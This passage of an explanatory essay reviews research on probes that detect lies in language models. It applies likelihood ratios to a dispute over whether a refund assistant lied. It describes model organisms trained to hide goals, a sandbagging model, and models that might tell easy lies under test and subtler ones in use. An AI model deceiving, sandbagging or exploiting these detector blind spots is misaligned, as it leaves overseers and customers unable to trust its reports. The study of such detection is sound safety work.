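| Lie probe (2025 recipe) | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

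Balanced accuracy can be turned into a statement about errors. With *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-positive rate,

balanced accuracy = ((1 − *m*) + (1 − *f*)) / 2, so *m* + *f* = 2 × (1 − balanced accuracy)

On trained lies, the two error rates therefore add up to 0.96 for the lie probe and 0.70 for the Did-You-Lie probe. If the false-positive rate had stayed at the intended 1 percent, the lie probe would have missed about 95 percent of the lies and the Did-You-Lie probe about 69 percent. But the false-positive rate may well have changed, and a detector that flags everything, and so misses no lies, also has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. A developer that reports only balanced accuracy has not disclosed the probe's miss rate.

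The AUROC figures show that the threshold was part of the problem. The lie probe scored a random trained lie above a random honest statement three times out of four, but the threshold that the researchers had set on ordinary chat hardly separated the two groups. In the refund case, a threshold set on general conversation could fail in the same way, even if the probe ranked the assistant's replies reasonably well.

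The chain-of-thought judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the same organisms, but Cooney and colleagues warn that their design inflates this figure. The judge reads the model's reasoning, and they kept a lie only if that reasoning revealed the model's belief. The test therefore excluded lies that left no trace in the reasoning, which the judge would have been most likely to miss. On the prompted lies, the judge's balanced accuracy was close to chance for models that write no reasoning before they answer, at 0.53 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.52 for Gemma-2-9B. A wrong answer to a trivia question, without any reasoning, gives the judge almost no basis for telling a lie from a mistake.

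To test whether the training or the type of lie caused the failures, the researchers put the gender secret in the system prompt of an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B instead of training it into the model. The lie probe and the unrelated questions still performed at chance, so they fail on this type of lie whether the secret is trained or prompted. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its lower scores on the trained gender organisms. A developer who tested that probe by prompting a model to lie, which is the easiest test to run, would have missed this problem.

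Cooney and colleagues say that a moderately accurate lie detector can help an auditor decide where to look, but that supporting a claim such as "the model does not believe it has this goal, with at least 95 percent probability" requires much higher accuracy. They conclude that current detectors fall far short of that standard. A developer that rests its defense on a probe reading is making this more demanding kind of claim.

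All 13 organisms come from two closely related models and learned to lie by imitating a prompted copy, so lies that emerge in ordinary training might be easier or harder to catch than theirs. None was trained to evade the detectors, and such training would presumably raise the miss rate. Tests across the field are also circular, because researchers can include a lie only after proving that the model believed otherwise, and that proof is itself a form of lie detection. Every published miss rate therefore leaves out lies that nobody can prove.

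### Kinds of lie the probe was not trained on

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a benchmark of lies that differ in the model's reason for lying and in the subject of the lie. Existing detectors scored near chance on many parts of it. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested whether other probe designs would do better. They trained six kinds of probe, from linear ones to ones that combine pairs of features, on activations from two depths of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Their training data included examples from DolusChat, a collection of about 65,000 fabrications, omissions and exaggerations.

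No probe design solved the problem of missed lies. At the shallower depth, a standard linear probe caught 91 percent of the lies in a game where the model had to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it was human, but only 8 percent of the lies from a model trained to hide the user's gender. It caught 1 percent of the lies in which the model denied knowing how to do something hazardous, although it had shown that it knew. The AUROC for those denials was 0.14, which means that if one lie is paired with one honest reply, the probe scored the honest reply as more deceptive in 86 percent of pairs. A developer accused of such a lie would almost certainly have got a result from this probe that indicated no deception.

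High detection rates in these results can also mislead. The same probe caught 96 percent of the wrong answers that the model chose on multiple-choice questions in a harmful context, but its AUROC was only 0.64. AUROC is the share of pairs of a lie and an honest answer in which the lie scores higher. This includes every pair in which the probe flagged only the lie, so the AUROC must be at least 0.96 × (1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of honest answers flagged. The probe therefore flagged at least a third of the honest answers, which is partly why it caught nearly all the lies.

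Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes on half of each test set and tested them on the other half. These probes reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the gender lies and at least 0.94 on the denials of hazardous knowledge. The activations therefore differed between the two classes, and the ordinary probes relied on the wrong feature. But a probe trained on the test set itself can exploit any difference between the classes, so these figures don't prove that the model carries a clean signal of lying.

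Some apparent misses may be labeling errors. Cooney and colleagues asked another model to check the answer keys of the multiple-choice questions in Liars' Bench, using the replies from Llama-3.3-70B. The checking model disagreed with the key for 13 percent of the replies labeled honest and 34 percent of those labeled lies. It can be wrong, but manual spot checks of the underlying question set found a similarly high error rate. If the key is wrong, nobody knows whether the model lied, so a detector's score on that reply means little. The test of hidden gender has a comparable weakness if the model never fully adopted the belief about gender.

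Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, traced much of the unevenness to the wording of the honest and dishonest instructions used in training. They trained 2,000 probes of the 2025 type on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instructions, the sentences, the tokens and the layer. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, and no other factor explained more than 3 percent. When they repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0 percent.

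With the original instructions, the mean AUROC over ten sets of lies was 0.689. The score was 0.984 for the game in which the model had to convince a user of something false, but 0.374 for a part of the MASK benchmark in which pressure leads models to contradict facts they know. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the MASK score to 0.697, which is still poor. The best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each set after seeing the results gave an average of 0.797.

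So a probe has no single accuracy that a developer could quote. In the refund case, the relevant test would use false claims that a task is complete, from an assistant instructed to end the conversation. The finding also means that whoever writes the training instructions has much influence over the probe's reading.

### Why a probe may report "true" for the wrong reason

A probe learns whatever separates true statements from false ones in its training data. In most datasets, the true statements are also usually the more probable continuation of the text and what the model was instructed to say. A probe that has learned one of these properties instead of truth will score well until it is tested on statements where that property doesn't match truth.

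von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, most of them at the German research institute Fraunhofer HHI, created such cases deliberately. They built three tests in which the true answer lacks a property that normally accompanies truth:

- *Likelihood*: earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, which makes the false answer more probable than the true one.
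- *Persona belief*: the system prompt gives the model a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not express it.
- *Compliance*: the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The probe then scores "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama-3.3-70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate the false answer as more truthful.

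| Probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe trained on bare statements | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| 2025 lie probe, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| 2025 lie probe, role-play training | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Lie probe trained on DolusChat | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

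On this model, every earlier probe failed at least one of the tests. The compliance results are the most worrying for the honest-error defense, because the truth probe scored the obedient wrong answer higher than the disobedient right one in 93 percent of pairs. In the refund case, announcing a refund was an easy way to obey the shop's instructions, so a probe that tracks obedience instead of truth could give the announcement a favorable reading. An arithmetic question with a formatting rule is very different from a customer complaint, so the test can't show that this would happen, but it does give the developer a possibility to rule out.

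von Klinski and colleagues also tested probes on 15 personas that reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 replies from three models. When the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from a persona, most earlier probes reached AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. The researchers then placed both kinds of answer under the same persona prompt. The 2025 probe with honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and the Did-You-Lie probe from 0.901 to 0.328. Much of their earlier success had apparently come from recognizing the prompt.

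For these tests, the researchers defined a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant believes, even if the active persona agrees with it. They chose this definition for safety, because the user hears the same falsehood in either case. Under the definition of honest error, a probe that follows a sincere persona's beliefs would be right, so some of the failures would no longer count as failures. This does not excuse the failures on the compliance test, where no persona holds the wrong belief.

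As a remedy, the researchers also trained the new probe on questions that the system prompt orders the model to answer incorrectly, and labeled the answers by whether they are true. In this part of the training data, the obedient and likely answer is false. They acknowledge that this makes the probe's perfect scores on the three tests unsurprising. Its AUROC of 0.976 on the personas under a shared prompt is better evidence. The researchers expect that other misleading properties remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on the personas.

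#### A proof about training on honest behavior

A developer might try to avoid these problems by training a truth probe only on conversations in which its model behaved well. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that the developer can't establish what such a probe measures.

The argument uses a small game. The system prompt tells the model that an access flag is set to 0 or 1. A user who says he is an ally should get the true value, and a user who says he is a rival should get the opposite. Two labels apply to every round: the true value, and the answer that the rules prescribe. With allies they are always the same. A probe trained on ally rounds to predict the true value thus receives exactly the same data as one trained to predict the prescribed answer, and the fitting procedure returns the same probe. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite. Reversing the labels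 turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*, so on rival rounds

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

However well the probe does on further ally rounds, nothing in them can reveal which of the two it is reading.

Jayabahu then trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered every rival falsely. At the model's final layer, a truth probe trained on ally rounds classified nearly every lie on rival rounds as true, with an AUROC of 0.006 averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of round, with the true value as the label, reached 1.000 on the same activations, so they did contain the information that the first probe missed. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

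The inversion does not always happen. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the flag said, the ally-trained probe still scored 0.815 and 0.969. But small changes can have a large effect. On one version of the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, two probes both classified every ally round correctly, yet one scored 0.080 on rival rounds and the other 0.986. A developer who tested either probe only on honest conversations could have found no errors.

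The game is artificial. Its answers are single tokens, and the prompt states the flag's value, so the successful probe may just be detecting a copy of the prompt. When the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of round could still recover it in the deeper layers, but none of the models lied reliably in that version. Whatever the game's limits, a probe can learn to separate truth from the expected answer only if its training data contains cases where they differ. Those cases are usually known lies, and a developer that insists its model has never lied may have none to provide.

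A probe trained on facts the model knows could likewise be detecting either truth or the model's belief, because the two labels are identical for those facts. They differ only where the model is sincerely wrong. In Yang and Jia's study, probe scores on wrong answers tracked the model's later retractions better than they tracked the facts, which suggests that some truth probes track belief more closely than truth. Each developer would have to show that its own probe does so.

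### Stronger results on hidden beliefs

More training data and larger probes have produced much better results. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on eight model organisms, seven with hidden behaviors from the UK AI Security Institute's study and one of their own, Bird Labs. The probes had to distinguish a model's false denials of its real goal from its true denials of goals it did not have. On five of the eight organisms, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. The two gender organisms reached 0.81 and 0.83, and the math sandbagger, a disputed case, only 0.63. The median was 0.908, compared with 0.75 for the best probes in the Institute's study. That comparison is rough because the sets of organisms differ, but the improvement appears to be real.

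These results also have a selection effect, because the researchers again kept only lies that the chain of thought revealed. Even if the probe is not run on that text, a model that has just written down its secret may represent it more strongly than one that lies without doing so. The threshold came from each organism's own honest answers about hidden goals. This is better practice than using general chat, but a developer could do the same only if it had replies from its assistant that it knew to be honest.

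Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared the probe with a much simpler measure. They asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and looked at the probability it gave to admitting the lie rather than denying it. The median AUROC of this self-report was 0.913, slightly above the probe's. For these organisms, reading the activations added little to what the model's output probabilities already showed.

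On the political falsehoods, the AUROC was at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model. The researchers also applied a fixed threshold, set to flag 5 percent of the honest examples in their training collection. On the Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, two of the four probe designs flagged 86 to 100 percent of the deceptive answers and at most 4 percent of the truthful ones. On Kimi K3, none of the four flagged a truthful answer. Two caught every deceptive answer, but the other two caught only 43 percent and 17 percent. The worst probe therefore missed 83 percent of the lies, even though it ranked lies above truthful answers almost perfectly.

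A third test comes closer to an everyday falsehood. The researchers selected multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way in all ten tries, then told it that the answer key marked a different choice. If the model switched to that choice and argued for it without mentioning the key, they counted the reply as deceptive. They then asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key, filled in "Yes." as its response, and read its activations.

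At the 5 percent threshold, their largest probe flagged between 53 and 97 percent of these lies on seven models, with false-positive rates of 7 percent or less. Its AUROCs were near 1 on the Qwen models in that group. The two simpler designs, which read a single token, flagged at most 42 percent of the lies on any model. On two of the smallest models, the larger designs wrongly flagged between 20 and 97 percent of the honest replies.

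These are the best published figures for hidden beliefs, and a developer using this kind of probe would have a stronger case than one using the 2025 recipe. But the best design's miss rate on the answer-key test ranged from 3 to 47 percent depending on the model, so a developer would have to measure it on the model the customer spoke to.

### The missing control group

All of these rates come from comparing lies with honest statements that were almost always true. For the defense, the test should compare lies with honest mistakes.

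In most of the studies, researchers deliberately excluded mistakes to be sure the model knew the answer. For Varied Deception, Cooney and colleagues dropped every question a model got wrong under a neutral prompt. In their tests on model organisms, the honest replies were accurate answers about behaviors the model does not have. von Klinski and colleagues discarded questions the default assistant answered incorrectly. In the hidden-goal tests of Hollinsworth and colleagues, the honest denials were true, and in the political tests another model had judged the honest answers truthful. Jayabahu notes that rounds where the model made an error could help show what an ally-trained probe follows, but reports no such comparison.

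Cooney and colleagues found one natural source of innocent falsehoods. Without any special training, Llama-3.3-70B wrongly "confessed" to hidden behaviors on 17.5 to 20 percent of the questions about them, though it had no such behaviors and no obvious reason to lie. These replies could be sincere errors or guesses, and a probe's scores on them would be interesting in either case. When the researchers trained the Did-You-Lie probe, they removed examples in which an honest model falsely admitted to lying. That is reasonable for a clean training set, but it also removes the kind of case on which the defense depends.

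The answer-key test comes closest to being an exception. Hollinsworth and colleagues defined belief as the model's consistent answer, correct or not. A model that gives the same wrong choice ten times out of ten, and repeats it when the key agrees, would count as honest. Some of the honest replies may therefore contain sincere mistakes, though the results do not list them separately. Even those would not quite be the control group that the defense needs, because the probe scored the model's "Yes." to the question about the answer key. In an honest reply, that "Yes." is true even if the answer to the original question is wrong.

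Without such a control group, a published false-positive rate does not show how a probe classifies mistakes. A probe that responds partly to whether a statement is false would flag many honest mistakes as lies. A probe that responds to whether the model is following instructions would flag neither mistakes nor lies the model was instructed to tell. Both probes could have excellent scores on a test that compares lies with true statements. How much a favorable reading should count therefore depends on which kind of probe the developer used.

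Researchers could build the missing test with existing methods. They could use synthetic document fine-tuning to give one copy of a model a false belief, and confirm the belief with neutral prompts. A second copy would keep the correct belief but have an incentive to state the same falsehood. Both copies would give the same false answer, and researchers could check whether the probe distinguishes the lie from the honest error.

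For the refund assistant, a developer could replay the conversation with two tool results. In one version, the refund tool would wrongly report success. In the other, it would return an error while the assistant was still under pressure from the shop's instructions to close the complaint. The developer would keep only the runs in which the assistant announced a refund. A probe might separate the two groups just by detecting that the announcement contradicts the error message, which anyone could see in the log. The developer would therefore also need cases in which the log does not show whether the assistant lied or made an honest mistake, since those are the cases where it would want to rely on a probe.

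## Calculating how much a favorable reading should count

To decide how far a negative test result lowers the chance that a patient is ill, a doctor compares how often ill people get that result with how often healthy people get it. The first rate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. The same method works for a probe.

*Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004), a short guide for readers of the medical journal *BMJ*, uses smoking history as a test for obstructive airway disease. Of 148 patients with the disease, 28.4 percent had smoked heavily (at least a pack a day for 40 years, or the equivalent), compared with 1.4 percent of 144 people without it. The likelihood ratio is 28.4/1.4, or about 20, so heavy smoking strongly suggests the disease. The absence of heavy smoking has a ratio of 71.6/98.6, or 0.73, and is only weak evidence against the disease, because most patients with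 the disease had not smoked that much either. Likewise, a negative reading from a lie probe is weak evidence of honesty if most lies also produce one.

### The likelihood ratio of a negative reading

Suppose an investigator has 200 disputed statements, 100 of them lies and 100 honest mistakes. The odds of a lie, meaning the number of lies divided by the number of honest mistakes, are 1. A probe flags 80 percent of the lies and 5 percent of the mistakes. That leaves 20 lies and 95 mistakes unflagged, so the odds that an unflagged statement is a lie are 20/95, or about 0.21.

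With *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, a negative reading keeps a share 1 − *d* of the lies and a share 1 − *f* of the honest mistakes. The likelihood ratio of a negative reading is therefore

(1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*)

and Bayes' theorem gives the new odds:

odds of a lie after the reading = odds before × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*)

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. In the example, 0.21/1.21 is 17 percent, which matches 20 lies among 115 negative readings. A likelihood ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0 would rule out a lie. Deeks and Altman report that doctors usually treat a ratio below 0.1 as strong evidence against a diagnosis and one above 10 as strong evidence for it.

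The denominator cannot exceed 1, so the ratio can never be lower than the miss rate. If a probe misses 27 percent of lies, the ratio for a negative reading will be at least 0.27, however low the probe's false-positive rate is.

The false-positive rate in the formula also has to be the rate for honest mistakes, which may be higher than the published rate for true statements or ordinary chat. If the probe in the example flagged 60 percent of honest mistakes instead of 5 percent, the ratio would be 0.20/0.40, or 0.5. If it flagged mistakes as often as lies, the ratio would be 1. Using the published rate therefore makes a favorable reading count too much in the developer's favor whenever the probe responds partly to falsehood itself.

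The calculation leaves out guesses and trained reflexes, so a negative reading can make a lie less likely without favoring honest error over a guess.

### The refund case from even odds

Suppose the customer and the developer agree to start from even odds that the refund assistant lied. The table shows how much a negative reading should change those odds, for four detection rates and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It also shows how much the reading would have changed them if the probe had flagged a lie. In that case the likelihood ratio is *d*/*f*, because the probe flags a share *d* of lies and a share *f* of honest mistakes.

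| Detection rate | Ratio if the probe reports no lie | Chance of a lie | Ratio if the probe flags a lie | Chance of a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 5% | 95 | 99% |
| 73.2% | 0.27 | 21% | 73 | 99% |
| 31% | 0.70 | 41% | 31 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.96 | 49% | 5 | 83% |

The 95 percent rate is the lower end of the range first reported for the 2025 lie probe, and 73.2 percent is the corrected figure that Cooney and colleagues obtained on role-playing scenarios. The two lower rates, 31 percent for the Did-You-Lie probe and 5 percent for the lie probe, are derived from the probes' median balanced accuracies on trained lies at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

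If a probe detects 31 percent of lies and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest statements, a flag is strong evidence of a lie, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence of honesty. Suppose the refund announcement has a 50 percent chance of being a lie before the probe is read. A flag raises that chance to 97 percent, while no flag lowers it only to 41 percent. Because the false-positive rate is so low, a lie is 31 times as likely as an honest statement to be flagged (0.31/0.01). But a lie is still about 0.7 times as likely as an honest statement to go unflagged (0.69/0.99), so a favorable reading changes the estimate much less.

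The high likelihood ratios for accusing readings assume that the probe flags only 1 percent of honest mistakes. If it flags 20 percent instead, the Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy of 0.65 implies a detection rate of 50 percent, and the likelihood ratio for an accusing reading drops from 31 to 2.5. The ratio for a negative reading changes little, from 0.70 to 0.63. An accuser therefore mainly needs evidence about the false-positive rate, while a developer mainly needs evidence about the detection rate.

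If a lie is as likely as not before the reading, the probe must detect about 95 percent of lies for a negative reading to give the 95 percent confidence that Cooney and colleagues ask for. The strongest probe they report for GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models in their study, had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on prompted lies. If its false-positive rate were 1 percent, it would detect 83 percent of those lies, and the chance of a lie after a negative reading would be 15 percent.

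The detection rate should also come from the exact procedure the developer used. Cooney and colleagues trained versions of the Did-You-Lie probe on different wordings of the follow-up question. On DeepSeek-V3.2, balanced accuracy was 0.87 when the question was whether the model had lied and 0.73 when it was whether the model had been honest. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a negative reading would have a ratio of 0.25 with the question about lying and 0.54 with the question about honesty.

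Small tests also make the ratio uncertain. In the study that Deeks and Altman use, only two people without airway disease had smoked heavily, so the ratio of 20 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 83. For a negative reading, the uncertain number is usually the count of missed lies. A developer whose probe catches all 20 known lies in a test has not shown that the miss rate is zero, because a probe that misses 14 percent of lies would still catch all 20 about one time in twenty.

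#### Starting from other odds

Even odds make probes easy to compare, but in a real dispute other evidence may justify different starting odds. If the tool log shows an error message just before the assistant announced the refund, an investigator might start with a 90 percent chance of a lie, or odds of 9 to 1. A negative reading with a likelihood ratio of 0.27 would lower that chance to 71 percent. Even the probe that detects 95 percent of lies would lower it only to 31 percent.

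A low starting chance can make a nearly useless probe look impressive. Suppose everyone agrees at the outset that assistants like this one lie in 10 percent of such cases. A negative reading with a likelihood ratio of 0.96 lowers that chance to 9.6 percent. The developer could announce that its analysis puts the chance of a lie below 10 percent, although the probe contributed almost nothing to that figure. A developer that quotes a final probability should therefore state the starting odds and the likelihood ratio separately.

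All of these figures also assume that the developer took only one reading and would have published it whatever the result. A favorable reading is weaker evidence if the developer picked it as the best of several.

### Why a monitoring threshold is wrong for exoneration

A company that monitors a million honest replies with a false-positive rate of 1 percent has 10,000 false alarms to investigate, so it will accept many missed lies to keep that number down.

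A probe monitoring an agent can also have several chances to detect deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on AI agents that secretly pursued a side task while doing ordinary work, and scored every step the agents took. On the largest Qwen model they tested, at a 1 percent false-positive rate, their best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a text-reading monitor did. If its misses were independent, a probe that flagged only 31 percent of such steps would have a 98 percent chance of flagging at least one out of ten. The refund dispute concerns a single announcement, so the probe may get only one chance.

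A negative reading is informative only if the threshold is low enough that few lies pass. The table below shows the effect of lowering the threshold, using invented counts for a laboratory that has scored 1,000 lies and 1,000 honest mistakes. The last column again starts from even odds.

| Probe score | Lies | Honest mistakes | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 20 | 400 | 0.05 | 5% |
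| 0.1 to 0.3 | 100 | 300 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 230 | 200 | 1.15 | 53% |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 340 | 90 | 3.8 | 79% |
| Above 0.9 | 310 | 10 | 31 | 97% |

With the threshold at 0.9, the probe flags 31 percent of lies and 1 percent of honest mistakes, and a negative reading has a ratio of 0.70. With the threshold at 0.3, it flags 88 percent of lies and 30 percent of honest mistakes. The ratio for a negative reading then falls to 0.12/0.70, or 0.17, and the chance of a lie falls to 15 percent. The lower threshold would be a poor basis for accusing anyone, because a positive reading would have a ratio of only 2.9.

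The score itself is more useful than the verdict at either threshold. At the threshold of 0.9, scores of 0.05 and 0.8 are both negative readings, but 0.05 is good evidence of honesty, while 0.8 makes a lie *more* likely than it was before the test.

Deeks and Altman warn that forcing a graded result into two categories may discard useful information. In their smoking data, people below 40 "pack years" have a combined ratio of 0.73. Those between 20 and 40 have a ratio of 1.01, so their history is no evidence either way, while lighter smokers have a ratio of 0.55. People who never smoked, or smoked for less than a year, have a higher ratio than the lighter smokers, at 0.76, although the confidence intervals overlap. Ratios don't always fall as the measurement falls, so a developer has to measure what a low score means on replies of the relevant kind. *Refining clinical diagnosis with likelihood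 ratios* gives another example, a blood test for the enzyme creatine kinase, where doctors can calculate a ratio for each level.

The invented probe has an AUROC of about 0.87, while both real probes that Cooney and colleagues tested had a median of 0.75 on trained lies. If the scores of lies and honest statements follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 that catches 95 percent of lies would also flag about three quarters of honest statements. Only 5 percent of lies would pass, compared with about a quarter of honest statements, which gives a ratio of 0.20. Such a probe could clear some honest models fairly well, but most would fail the test.

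### When nobody knows what kind of lie it would have been

The formula needs the detection rate for the kind of lie the assistant would have told if it had lied. A developer seldom knows what kind that is. The assistant might have lied because the shop's instructions put it under pressure, or because training had taught it to claim that tasks were complete. A probe may catch one kind and miss the other.

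Suppose the two kinds are equally likely, and the probe detects 95 percent of one and 5 percent of the other. It then detects half of all the lies the assistant might have told. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent,

likelihood ratio = (½ × 0.05 + ½ × 0.95) / 0.99 = 0.51

A negative reading lowers the chance of a lie from 50 to 34 percent. Further work on the lies that the probe already catches cannot help much, because raising their detection rate from 95 to 100 percent would lower the ratio only to 0.48, and the chance of a lie to 32 percent. The developer would gain more by improving detection of the difficult lies, or by showing that the assistant was unlikely to have told one.

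The second approach can work. If the difficult kind accounts for only 10 percent of the possible lies, the ratio is 0.14 and the chance of a lie is 12 percent. To argue for such a low share, a developer could disclose how it trained the assistant and show that the training never rewarded it for claiming without grounds that it had completed a task. If the difficult kind accounts for 90 percent, the ratio is 0.87 and the reading is almost worthless.

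Published detection rates differ as widely as those in this example. Moustafa and colleagues found that the same probe detected 91 percent of one kind of lie and 1 percent of another. If both kinds were equally likely, the probe would miss 54 percent of lies on average, so the likelihood ratio of a negative reading could not be below 0.54, whatever the false-positive rate. They also note that detectors often fail on new kinds of lie, particularly when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie. A developer most needs a probe in disputes that the transcript cannot settle.

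Better probes do not remove the problem. For the Bird Labs model's denials to enterprise customers, a negative reading has a ratio of 0.06, based on the detection rate Hollinsworth and colleagues measured. Most doctors would consider that low enough in a diagnostic test. For the math sandbagger's denials, the ratio is 0.97 if those denials were lies. In the test where models were told that the answer key had marked a different choice, the best probe's ratio ranged from about 0.03 to 0.5, depending on the model.

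A developer that knows what kind of lie is at issue can use a probe designed for it. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes for 16 types of deception, such as forgery and evasion, and tested them on artificial examples of each type. The matching probe beat the general one on 12 of the 16 types, and several matching probes separated honest from deceptive replies almost perfectly. But the matching probe was among the best three for only eight types, and the researchers knew which type each deceptive reply belonged to because they had asked the model to produce it. In a real dispute, the developer would have to identify the type from other evidence before looking at the scores.

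Cooney and colleagues also point out that a capable model might recognize that researchers are testing a lie detector, tell easily detected lies during the test, and keep subtler ones for ordinary use. They know of no direct study of this in lie detection. If it happened, the detection rate measured in the laboratory would apply to a kind of lie that the customer never encountered.

### Several probes that agree

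A developer could try to strengthen its case by running more probes. If two probes each detect 73.2 percent of lies and their errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two negative readings then have a combined ratio of 0.27 × 0.27, or 0.07, and leave a 7 percent chance of a lie.

Independence here means that the second probe still catches 73.2 percent of the lies that the first probe missed. Without that assumption, the correct calculation for probes A and B is

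ratio for both = ratio for A × (share of the lies A missed that B also misses) / (share of the honest mistakes A passed that B also passes)

If B misses every lie that A missed and passes every honest mistake that A passed, the last fraction is 1, and the second reading leaves the chance of a lie at 21 percent. That stays true however many such probes the developer runs.

Probes can share a weakness without being identical. Suppose again that the assistant's lie, if it told one, is equally likely to be of an easy kind that each probe detects 95 percent of the time or a difficult kind that each detects 5 percent of the time. Suppose also that the probes' errors are independent within each kind. After one negative reading, any lie that remains is 95 percent likely to be of the difficult kind, which the next probe will probably miss too. Two negative readings have a combined ratio of

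(½ × 0.05² + ½ × 0.95²) / 0.99² = 0.46

and leave a 32 percent chance of a lie, compared with 34 percent after one. Five negative readings leave 29 percent. A developer that multiplied the laboratory figures for two probes, as if both always detected 95 percent of lies, would put the chance at 0.3 percent.

Some evidence suggests that real probes overlap in this way. Natarajan and colleagues compared the scores that their 16 deception probes gave to the same replies. The scores from six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had correlations between 0.84 and 0.97, although the probes' training instructions described different behavior. The researchers conclude that these probes read largely the same direction in the model's activations. High correlations alone don't prove that the probes make the same mistakes, because two highly accurate probes would also agree with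 each other. To check for shared mistakes, a developer would need the correlation between the probes' scores on known lies, or a count of the lies that one probe missed and another caught.

Von Klinski and colleagues provide more direct evidence of shared errors. In their compliance test on Llama-3.3-70B, eight of the nine earlier probes tended to score the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the correct one, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. Different research groups designed these probes, and the training material ranged from thousands of factual statements to a single question about whether the model was a helpful AI. The ninth probe had an AUROC of 0.956, but it was not a reliable safeguard, because it ranked false answers above true ones on most of the persona replies and on every pair in another of the three tests.

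These are rankings, so they don't give the share of wrong answers that each probe would pass at a particular threshold. They do show that probes from separate laboratories can make the same error for the same reason. If the refund assistant announced the refund to comply with the shop's instructions, eight favorable readings from such probes might all result from the same response to obedience.

Probes trained on the same data can also give different readings. On Kimi K3's political falsehoods, two of the four designs that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested caught every lie at a fixed threshold, while the other two missed most of them. A negative reading from a stronger design would have been very informative even after a negative reading from a weaker one, but in the reverse order the second reading would have added almost nothing. An additional probe's value therefore depends on which lies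 it catches that the others miss, and the developer has to measure that on known lies.

### The ratio of a belief reading

For a belief reading, the likelihood ratio is

(share of knowing falsehoods that the probe reports as true) / (share of honest errors that the probe reports as true)

Researchers have measured how often probes classify lies as true (the numerator) for some kinds of lie. Berger's truth probes flagged about 84 percent of the lies that two small models chose from a list, and classified the other 16 percent or so as true. Nobody appears to have measured how often probes classify false statements as true when the model demonstrably believed them (the denominator), since researchers usually remove such statements from their tests.

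The missing figure could change the result completely. With a numerator of 0.16, the ratio would be:

- 0.16 if the probe reports every honest error as true, which leaves a 14 percent chance of a lie from even odds;
- 0.32 if it reports half of them as true, which leaves 24 percent;
- 1 if it reports only 16 percent of them as true, which leaves 50 percent.

In the last case, the probe would track whether a statement is true, regardless of what the model believed. It would then classify both lies and honest errors as false, except by mistake. The more accurately a probe tracks the facts instead of the model's beliefs, the less it can help show that a model's false statement was an honest error.

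Yang and Jia's results give some reason to expect a better figure, because their probes' scores on wrong answers predicted whether the model would later retract those answers. But their study had no separate proof that the model believed each answer when it gave it, and no group of lies for comparison, so a developer could not take the denominator from it.

The numerator is also uncertain, because Berger's models lied on instruction and truth probes might miss the assistant's kind of lie more often. If a truth probe classified as true 90 percent of any lies the assistant told about refunds, the ratio would be 0.9 even if the probe also classified every honest error as true. The chance of a lie would then fall only from 50 to 47 percent.

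## Checking the reading against other evidence

Nobody has measured how probes score honest mistakes, so the case for honest error has to rest mainly on other evidence. An investigator can gather most of it without reading activations, starting with the checks that take the least work and are hardest to dispute.

The checks use the three grounds on which Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute a belief to a model: contextual evidence, neutral elicitation and training. Any one of them is enough. Researchers use these grounds to show that a model knew its statement was false. A developer can also use them to show that the model believed a false statement, since the attributed belief doesn't have to be true. For example, if a faulty tool reports that a refund succeeded, the context contains clear evidence for "the refund has gone out". The grounds can also conflict. A log might show that a refund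 failed while the model, asked neutrally, keeps reporting that it succeeded, and the definition would then attribute both beliefs to the model. An investigator therefore has to weigh the grounds against each other.

### The record of the exchange

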